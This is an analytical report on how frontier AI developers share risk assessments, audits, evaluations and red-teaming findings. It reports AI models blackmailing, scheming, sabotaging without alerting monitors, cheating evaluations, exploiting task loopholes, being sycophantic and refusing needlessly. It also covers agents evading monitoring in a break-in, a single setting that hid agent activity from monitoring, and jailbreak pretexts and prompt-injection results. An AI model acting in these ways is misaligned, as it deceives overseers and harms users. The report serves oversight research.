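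The companies planning the authority can reply that they asked for government involvement and didn't get it. Hassabis also argued that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because testing at scale requires excellent staff and enormous computing resources. Zuckerberg thinks that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and he called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). His description better fits his earlier proposal that competing developers test one another's models, since under the accord each company hires an outsider.

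The companies have a good reason to keep some exchanges small, since a working jailbreak is more likely to leak as more people receive it. That doesn't justify excluding smaller developers from standard-setting. Bucknall and colleagues judged that even rival countries run minimal risks when they write common protocols together, so the authority would risk little by including Cohere or an open-model developer. The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer, because a voluntary body can't compel a company that refuses to join.

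### Which practices the three arrangements reach

| Practice | Forum agreement | Planned standards authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Partly: members can use findings to revise their safety policies | Possibly, through earlier promises | Partly: controls cover listed dangers |
| Evaluations | Yes: findings about dangerous capabilities | Yes: tests before release | Yes, within each company |
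| Red teaming | Yes: jailbreaks and other flaws | Possibly, as part of those tests | Not explicitly |
| Third-party audits | No | Yes: certification of auditors | Yes: each company hires an auditor |
| Alignment techniques | Marginally: training against known flaws | Not explicitly | Monitoring of alignment only |
| Information security | Yes: threats to models | Possibly, through earlier promises | Not explicitly |
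| Incident reporting | Partly: flaws and threats behind an incident | Yes: rules for reports | Only within the company |
| Segregation of duties | No | Possibly, through earlier promises | Marginally: separate people run and check the controls |
| Background checks | No | Possibly, through earlier promises | No |

None of the three arrangements yet provides for background checks. Members of the Forum can exchange profiles of attackers, which might help a company recognise a dangerous customer but would be little help in vetting a job applicant. The arrangements cover segregation of duties only slightly better. The accord separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, but an engineer acting alone could still copy the weights.

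The standards authority might eventually fill both gaps. CMSWire reported that companies promised in 2023 to limit knowledge of unreleased models to people who need it for their work, and to run programmes for detecting insider threats. If the authority turns old promises into detailed standards, it could include these two.

Alignment techniques have no proper channel either. A Forum member can report that its model gives dangerous answers when a request is framed as fiction, without revealing the training that fixed the problem. The recipient then has to work out a fix itself.

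Many developers are also missing from these arrangements. Of the three companies that failed the AI Safety Index, xAI has signed the accord but isn't in the Forum's pilot, while Mistral and DeepSeek have joined neither.

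## Do shared risk assessments and third-party audits make developers safer?

The 2024 table rates both risk assessments and third-party audits as easy to carry out, with little downside. It rates the safety benefit as moderate for risk assessments and low for audits. These ratings fit the least demanding version of each practice. A company can copy a rival's list of dangers in an afternoon, or let outsiders try a new model for a week before release. Estimating how likely its own model is to cause a disaster, or letting outsiders examine its internal systems, takes far more work.

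### The steps of a risk assessment

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what to do if it could.

A risk assessment starts by identifying hazards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes four features that warrant special treatment for a risk: the model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. A biological weapon has all four, so it is one of the hazards to assess.

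Next, the company works out how the harm would happen, a step called threat modelling. One of Meta's scenarios, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is a small group of people with low or moderate skill successfully carrying out complex laboratory procedures. The company asks where such a group would get stuck without AI. If they would get stuck on the laboratory work, a model that can explain why an experiment failed matters more than one that recites textbook biology.

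The company then sets thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making one without human help.

In the fourth step, the company estimates the risk. It tests the model, compares the results with its thresholds and judges how much danger would remain with safeguards in place. A full estimate would include numbers. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model contributes to an attack that kills 50,000 people amounts to five expected deaths a year.

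Finally, the company has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, it can add safeguards, release the model to fewer people or stop.

Companies can easily share the first three steps, because a pathogen is equally dangerous whichever model helped to grow it. But each company has to make its own estimate, which depends on its model and safeguards, and its own decision, which depends on how much risk its leaders will accept.

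### How safety frameworks spread

Developers publish their approach to these steps in safety frameworks, which say what risks a company tracks, at what thresholds it acts and how. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and METR counted how many of the twelve contained each of nine common elements:

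| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

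In a little over two years, an outline proposed by a small non-profit had spread to a dozen companies, including several in other countries. Few safety practices have spread so visibly through open publication. But METR counts only whether an element is present, and a single vague sentence can be enough.

### Wording and substance

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same companies' frameworks in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to write 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met the highest standard), and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three headings and another did it for the fourth, governance.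 Two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
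| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Best score on every criterion combined* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores look very different from METR's count. All twelve frameworks include some form of oversight, yet seven scored zero on internal audits and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Most have capability thresholds, but eight scored 10% or less on expressing them in numbers, and the frameworks often leave phrases like "meaningful uplift" undefined. No company states the risk it will accept as a combination of a disaster's probability and severity, so a company that calculated five expected deaths a year would have no limit to compare that number with.

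The last row of the table shows roughly how much companies could gain by copying one another. A company that adopted the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gain would be largest in governance, where the median is 20%, and much smaller in analysing risks, where no company has very good methods to copy. Some of the best passages come from companies behind the frontier. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly external audits, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills.

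Any competitor could have copied these passages, since they are all public. Most didn't, so a lack of information is probably not the main obstacle, at least in governance. A company may not want to create a committee that could delay a profitable release. The law may also discourage precise promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

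Some frameworks have become vaguer. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. A later version refers only to "historical rates". A company may have good reasons for such changes, but neither company explained its changes clearly. In February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length.

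Stelling and colleagues based their scores on what companies promised, without checking whether they kept those promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. But a careful company that writes little would score badly. The researchers also work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They disclose this, and they publish their reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

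The frameworks have spread a common vocabulary and a rough procedure. This is somewhat useful, because an employee or journalist who thinks a release is too risky can now point to a written threshold. The harder parts of risk assessment have spread much less, so "moderate" is a fair rating for the benefit of the practice but probably too high for the benefit of sharing it.

### When a threshold depends on rivals

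Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released something comparable. Under its framework, OpenAI can do this only if it confirms that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. Whether Google adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's highest threshold applies to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a rival's might not cross it.

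The companies have a reason for these clauses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others keep using weaker safeguards.

But every company can reason this way at once, and the Forum calls the result "risk creep". Suppose each company accepts any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. After ten releases that each raise the existing risk by 5%, the risk is 63% higher, even though no company has crossed its threshold.

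In this way a shared threshold can leave companies with no reason to be more careful than their least careful competitor. The problem is much smaller when the threshold uses a fixed comparison. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, refers to the tools of 2021, which stay the same whatever a rival releases. So the table's "low" downside rating seems right for sharing fixed thresholds but too optimistic for sharing thresholds that change with competitors' releases.

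The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what the norm is. That would make it harder for one company to fall behind the norm, but it wouldn't help if the norm were too lax.

### What an auditor can see

An outside auditor with enough access can show whether a company follows its safety framework, which the framework alone can't do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. It proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how confident anyone can be in the result. The table below combines the two lower levels with the simplest and the newest kinds of access.

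| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same product as any user | Jailbreaks and dangerous answers | Unreleased models and internal decisions |
| Special versions of a model, for weeks (level 1) | Models with filters turned off, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Abilities that the filters hide, weak safeguards in one system | Riskier models elsewhere in the company |
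| Documents and staff, for months (level 2) | Training and test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Tests that the company didn't run as described, decisions that broke its policy | Deliberate deception |
| Embedded evaluators | Live internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices | Faults in how the company monitors and confines its own AI agents | Anything outside the agreed scope |

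At level 3, auditors would spend years at a company with full access to its models and the authority to investigate any concern. Level 4 would add continuous checks designed to catch a company trying to deceive the auditors. Neither was feasible in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

They also explain how an accurate audit of one model can mislead readers who treat it as a verdict on the whole company. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a public chatbot reliably refuses to help with weapons. The company may also have a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions, or it may store the chatbot's weights on a poorly protected server.

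Shallow audits have some value. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and these groups tested GPT-5 for skills such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Outside testers have found loopholes that companies missed. But this testing reveals little about how a company uses its models internally, and several of the worst failures of 2026 began with internal use.

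### Auditors inside the companies

METR tried deeper methods for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made one very hard to shut down.

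In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system mislabel internal agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to notice the flaw.

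One person found in three weeks what the company had missed, which is good evidence that "low benefit" is wrong for deep audits. It is weaker evidence that audits prevent harm, because an audit makes a company safer only if the company fixes the problems in time. METR had issued its warning about rogue agents by June, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), yet OpenAI's models evaded the company's monitoring during the July break-in. METR had studied a somewhat different failure, and it acknowledges that it didn't design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account.

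Deep audits aren't easy either. The company has to vet the evaluators, give them secure computers and supervised rooms, and free its own engineers to answer questions. Even then, the access may be too narrow. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in, they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

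Both companies promised more in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

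Critics complained that few employees work under such restrictions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

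The four organisations can examine unreleased models, source code and training data, much more than most auditors can. But an evaluator who meets only approved employees is less likely to hear about a problem that managers don't know about or would prefer to keep quiet.

### How auditors carry practices between developers

An auditor with several clients can spread good practice without any client sending information to a rival. METR's staff have seen how a single setting at Anthropic could hide an agent's activity, so they would know to look for similar flaws at OpenAI. OpenAI could then fix its own system without learning anything confidential about Anthropic's.

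Published findings reach more developers than private ones. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in its risk study, and then a public one that any developer can read. Safety frameworks began with an outside evaluator's proposal. But confidentiality agreements make it hard to know how often a lesson from one audit leads to a fix at another developer.

A single auditor can also repeat the same mistake at every company it audits. If METR overlooks a type of failure at one company, it may well overlook it at the other three, and all four will feel reassured. Developers would be safer with several auditors using different methods, as in OpenAI's programme.

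### Leaks, shortages and dependence on clients

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices see more secrets than those who test a model remotely. They may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or learn how engineers approach a difficult problem, and they can't forget what they learned when they move to another client. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. American law already bars some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at a bank they have examined.

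Working on site also removes some risks, because a visiting evaluator can use a company computer in a locked room and doesn't need the remote login details that hackers could steal. With strict rules on later employment, an evaluator may in some respects be a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who might be free to go straight to a rival. The downside of a deep audit is higher than the table's "low", but developers can do a lot to reduce it.

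The shortage of auditors will take longer to fix. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take staff from research or testing models before release. Demand is about to grow because all six signatories of the White House Accord need an auditor and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. Companies in a hurry may settle for auditors who know too little or ask too few questions.

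An auditor also needs the company's cooperation, as METR admits. It let each of the four companies withdraw from its risk study without public notice. It also let them remove confidential details, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to those removals. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to block the report, but readers can't know what a fully independent auditor would have written.

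Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors will find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients because there are so few frontier developers. The researchers recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient auditors, and setting up a body to supervise the auditors. They also want other ways of paying for audits to be explored urgently.

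Control over publication matters as much as money. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI's four partners may publish only after the company has removed confidential information. Apollo has also secured the right to disclose the limits it worked under, which at least helps readers judge its reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

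### The dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute over how freely employees may talk to auditors began in October 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July break-in.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave him no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked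 intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not explain what this was. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedded assessors.

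The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to the researchers but concedes that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for keeping the details private. If the researchers did mishandle secrets, the risk of leaks through audits is real; otherwise, the company punished them for helping an auditor it had invited.

In either case, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November programme's approved lists make this clearer, but mainly by restricting who may talk. A better rule would protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope, and would name someone to settle doubtful cases quickly.

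### Audits required by law

A law could stop companies from withdrawing when an audit goes badly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to submit to review by "independent verification organizations". Developers would also have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents.

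The bill grew out of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who split it up so different committees could consider the parts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other bills had cleared the House Science Committee by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He said the pieces could be combined into one bill for a December vote.

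Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says outside audits have some support from both large developers and safety advocates. But the experts in a Delphi study by Romanosky and colleagues ranked mandatory audits among the least promising policies. A legal requirement would not by itself create more competent auditors, and a company could meet a weak requirement with a shallow review.

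The most disputed part of the original draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. Illinois already requires a yearly audit, so developers there could face stricter or looser checks, depending on what the federal reviewers are allowed to see and publish.

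## Can evaluations and red-teaming findings be shared without spoiling tests or helping attackers?

Auditors spend much of their time on evaluations and red teaming, and developers also do both themselves. The 2024 table rates evaluations as hard to carry out, with high benefit and high downside when companies share them. It rates red teaming as medium in difficulty, with high benefit and low downside. Evaluations get a high downside rating because rivals may learn of new capabilities from them. But red-team findings can also reveal capabilities, since a team that gets usable weapons advice out of a model has shown that the model can produce it.

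### Why good tests are expensive

Few people can write a good question about chemical or biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to consult specialists at every stage of a test, from writing the questions to interpreting the answers. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem is the first test from Scale's partnership with the US government's testing centre. It covers only chemistry and appeared about 20 months after Scale announced the partnership in February 2025.

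The tester also has to draw out the model's full ability. The Forum warns that small changes in a question's wording can make a large difference to scores, so testers ask for the same thing in several ways. They may also give the model extra attempts, tools and *scaffolding*, which is software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. If the scaffolding doesn't suit the model well, a dangerous model can look harmless.

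Some tests need a safe environment. To find out whether an AI agent would sabotage its employer, for example, testers might build a fictional company with files, email and staff, and cut it off from the internet. Such environments are hard to seal, as the July 2026 break-in showed. The model may also cheat. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that month finding cheating in its evaluations of frontier models.

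Finally, a score means little without something to compare it with. The Forum suggests measuring how much a model adds to what people can already find with a search engine. The most direct way is to recruit people and test them. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 26 of another 100 complete it with a model. Chance could easily produce that gap. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the developer could be fairly confident that the model had helped, but it would have to supervise 2,000 people.

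Red teaming usually needs no control group, and AI can now do some of the attacking. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had an AI agent look for bad behaviour in six models, 50 times each. Each attempt took about half an hour, for a total of about 25 hours of running time per model. A person with the right training still has to judge whether a recipe in a model's answer would work. The table rates red teaming "medium" because of liability, but the need for skilled labour alone would justify that rating.

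### The 2025 exercise

That experiment was part of the first major exchange of tests between two frontier developers. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

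Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the other's developer API, and each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other's tests could run. The companies wanted to know what the models might try to do in difficult, artificial situations, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

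Anthropic relied mainly on an AI agent that invented situations and played the people in them. The scores are averages over about 1,250 conversations, some 80 turns long. A Claude model graded the transcripts, nearly always without being told which model was being tested.

| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with serious harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
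| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Blackmail in a fictional company | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of attempts, o4-mini in 1%, in a version of the test modified for them |
| Sabotage without alerting a monitor | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they were more capable in Anthropic's test set-up |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models |
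| Jailbreaks: 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | OpenAI | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Questions that tempt a model to invent facts | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic concluded that none of the models was egregiously misaligned and that o3 was overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning agreeing with users or praising them too much.

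Both companies say they learned from the exercise. Anthropic got new evidence about Claude's limitations and ideas for improving its own tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on, and took o3's strong results as support for its view that models that reason before answering are safer. This is useful confirmation, but neither company names a danger that it fixed because of the other's tests. OpenAI points to improvements in GPT-5, but it launched that model about a month after the testing ended, so most of the work on it must have come earlier.

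The more surprising lessons were about testing itself. Anthropic had built its scaffolding for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. The scaffolding also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular. The sabotage test used each company's standard tool connections instead, but it also discarded the hidden reasoning between turns, so o3 and o4-mini may have looked less dangerous than they were.

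OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent jailbreaks by hand and found a different fault. The automatic grader recognised blunt refusals but often counted tactful ones as jailbreaks, and did so more often with the Claude models. If OpenAI had sent Anthropic only the scores, Anthropic might have spent weeks trying to fix a weakness that barely existed.

The exercise covered only models already released to the public, so a warning about bioweapons advice would have come after people could get that advice. By publication, GPT-5 had also superseded some of the OpenAI models that Anthropic had tested.

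### Later tests

The two companies don't seem to have published a second round. Accounts conflict about the deal they discussed in 2026. Mint described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan (2026), relying on a podcast's summary of the news, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information, which broke the story, wrote in its headline only that they had "neared" a deal.

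Ehsan suggests some reasons why cross-testing between rivals can fail. A tester learns where a rival's model is strong and where it breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. These worries are less convincing for commercial models, because any customer can already query them. A testing partner gains little beyond relaxed filters, and the 2025 exercise went ahead on the same basis. Ehsan also quotes Elon Musk's remark that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. That could well worry a company's lawyers, but Musk was speaking in favour of cross-testing, and fear of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to heed the warning.

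Governments have continued to run joint tests. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. Governments can run such tests even if the developer doesn't take part in any exchange with its competitors.

Governments have also seen models earlier than competitors have. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and reported on the test in November 2024, according to UK AISI. METR had access to the most capable internal models at four companies for its 2026 risk study. Companies evidently find it easier to show an unreleased model to outsiders that don't compete with them.

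Bowman and colleagues expect close exchanges between developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these exchanges take so much organising. They see more promise in publishing test materials, and Anthropic has released several sets. Publishing reaches many more developers but also makes the tests easier to spoil.

### When the questions leak

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web. If a test's questions and answers are public, they can end up in that text, and a later model may memorise them. Researchers call this *contamination*. For example, a model that can work out 40% of the answers on a 100-question test would normally score about 40. If it has memorised 30 of the answers, it will get those right along with about 28 of the other 70, and score about 58. Nobody can tell from the score alone that about 18 of those points come from memory.

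Contamination does more harm in a test of safeguards than in a test of dangerous knowledge, where an inflated score at least makes developers more careful. If a developer's safety training included the 60 forbidden questions in OpenAI's jailbreak test, the model would learn to refuse those questions but might still answer others like them. Its score would improve while making the public hardly any safer. This can happen by accident, but the Forum warns that a developer could also game a published test deliberately.

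The Forum's remedy is to publish some of the questions and hide the rest. Outside experts can judge the test's quality from the published part, and comparing a model's scores on the two parts can reveal a leak. If a model scores 58% on the public questions and 40% on equally hard hidden ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. Scale kept DualChem's data hidden for this reason. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The problem is real, although Scale sells evaluations and so has an interest in saying this.

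Keeping test questions hidden also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and OpenAI discovered its grading errors only because people read individual answers. Experts have to write replacements as old questions leak. A tester who questions a model on its developer's computers sends the developer every question. The terms that Mint reported would have barred OpenAI and Anthropic from keeping each other's data, but neither could easily have checked that the other had deleted it.

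### What results tell rivals

Sharing a good result may encourage competitors to hurry. FedScoop reports that models typically answered about 50% of DualChem's questions accurately and the best about 67%. A developer whose model scores 50% now knows that much higher scores are possible.

This probably matters little for released models, because companies advertise what those can do. It matters more when the model is still secret, or when nobody had thought to test for the skill. The 2025 exercise largely avoided the problem by covering only public models and mainly testing how they tend to behave.

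Results can also help attackers pick a target. The start-up Gray Swan tested how well models resist indirect prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. The attacks had a 94.3% chance of compromising one Nvidia model and a 2.3% chance of compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But a hospital choosing a model needs these figures just as much as an attacker does.

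Developers can reveal less by reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold. But if the threshold is 40%, a model that scored 4% and one that scored 39% both count as "below", and readers can't see that the second nearly crossed it. Testers can also pool their results, as in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. Pooling reveals less about any one company, but customers can't use the results to see which model to avoid. Developers can also give the full scores to a government and wait until the model's release to tell competitors, but competitors then lose the chance to look for the same danger in their own unreleased models.

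The table's "high" is therefore about right for results from secret models and for question sets whose answers would help someone build a weapon. It is too pessimistic for test methods and for most results on models the public can already use.

### Shared blind spots

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing helps developers avoid blind spots unique to one company. But if every developer adopts the same test, they can all miss what its makers missed, just as they can if they all rely on the same auditor.

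The 2025 exercise shows how a company that relied on a rival's test could easily overestimate the safety of its own model. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to persuade a model to ignore its standing instructions. Human red teamers had developed the conversations by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word against the others. The Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because the conversations targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI cautioned that Claude might have weaknesses that the test didn't cover. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems.

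A model can also score well on a safety test because it lacks a capability. Claude models resisted some jailbreaks in rarely spoken languages, apparently because they didn't understand the requests. A later model that knows those languages better may lose this protection.

Using several independent test makers reduces the problem. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions, UA.News reports. Its results also show why one test isn't enough. Google's Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes in its tasks 62.8% of the time, the highest rate UA.News mentions.

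Testing companies find it hard to stay independent, though. Gray Swan has developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it also assesses, and Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Using many different tests also makes scores harder to compare. Developers could agree on a small common set for comparison, but they should keep running their own tests because, as Bowman and colleagues point out, no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

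### Why one company's jailbreak matters to another

Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to train them to refuse requests. A model trained to refuse mostly direct requests for forbidden information may not refuse an indirect one, and a competitor's model may have the same weakness.

Some jailbreaks work on both companies' models. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past was the most effective disguise against both Claude models. It worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on the Claude models. Anthropic's automated search found that educational, fictional and role-playing pretexts drew harmful information from all six models.

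Weaknesses found in one model don't always exist in another. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted attacks phrased as questions about the past, and Gray Swan's tests gave results as far apart as 2.3% and 94.3% for different models. A rival's report gives a developer good reason to check its own model, but it may not find the same weakness.

The value of a warning depends on whether it leaves other companies time to fix the weakness before attackers find it. Suppose five companies' models share a weakness that attackers will discover on day 40, and each company needs 15 days to fix it. One company finds it through red-teaming on day 0 and fixes it by day 15. If that company then warns the other four, they can fix it by day 30. If it keeps quiet, they learn of the weakness on day 40 at the earliest, and each is exposed for at least 15 days, a combined total of at least 60 days.

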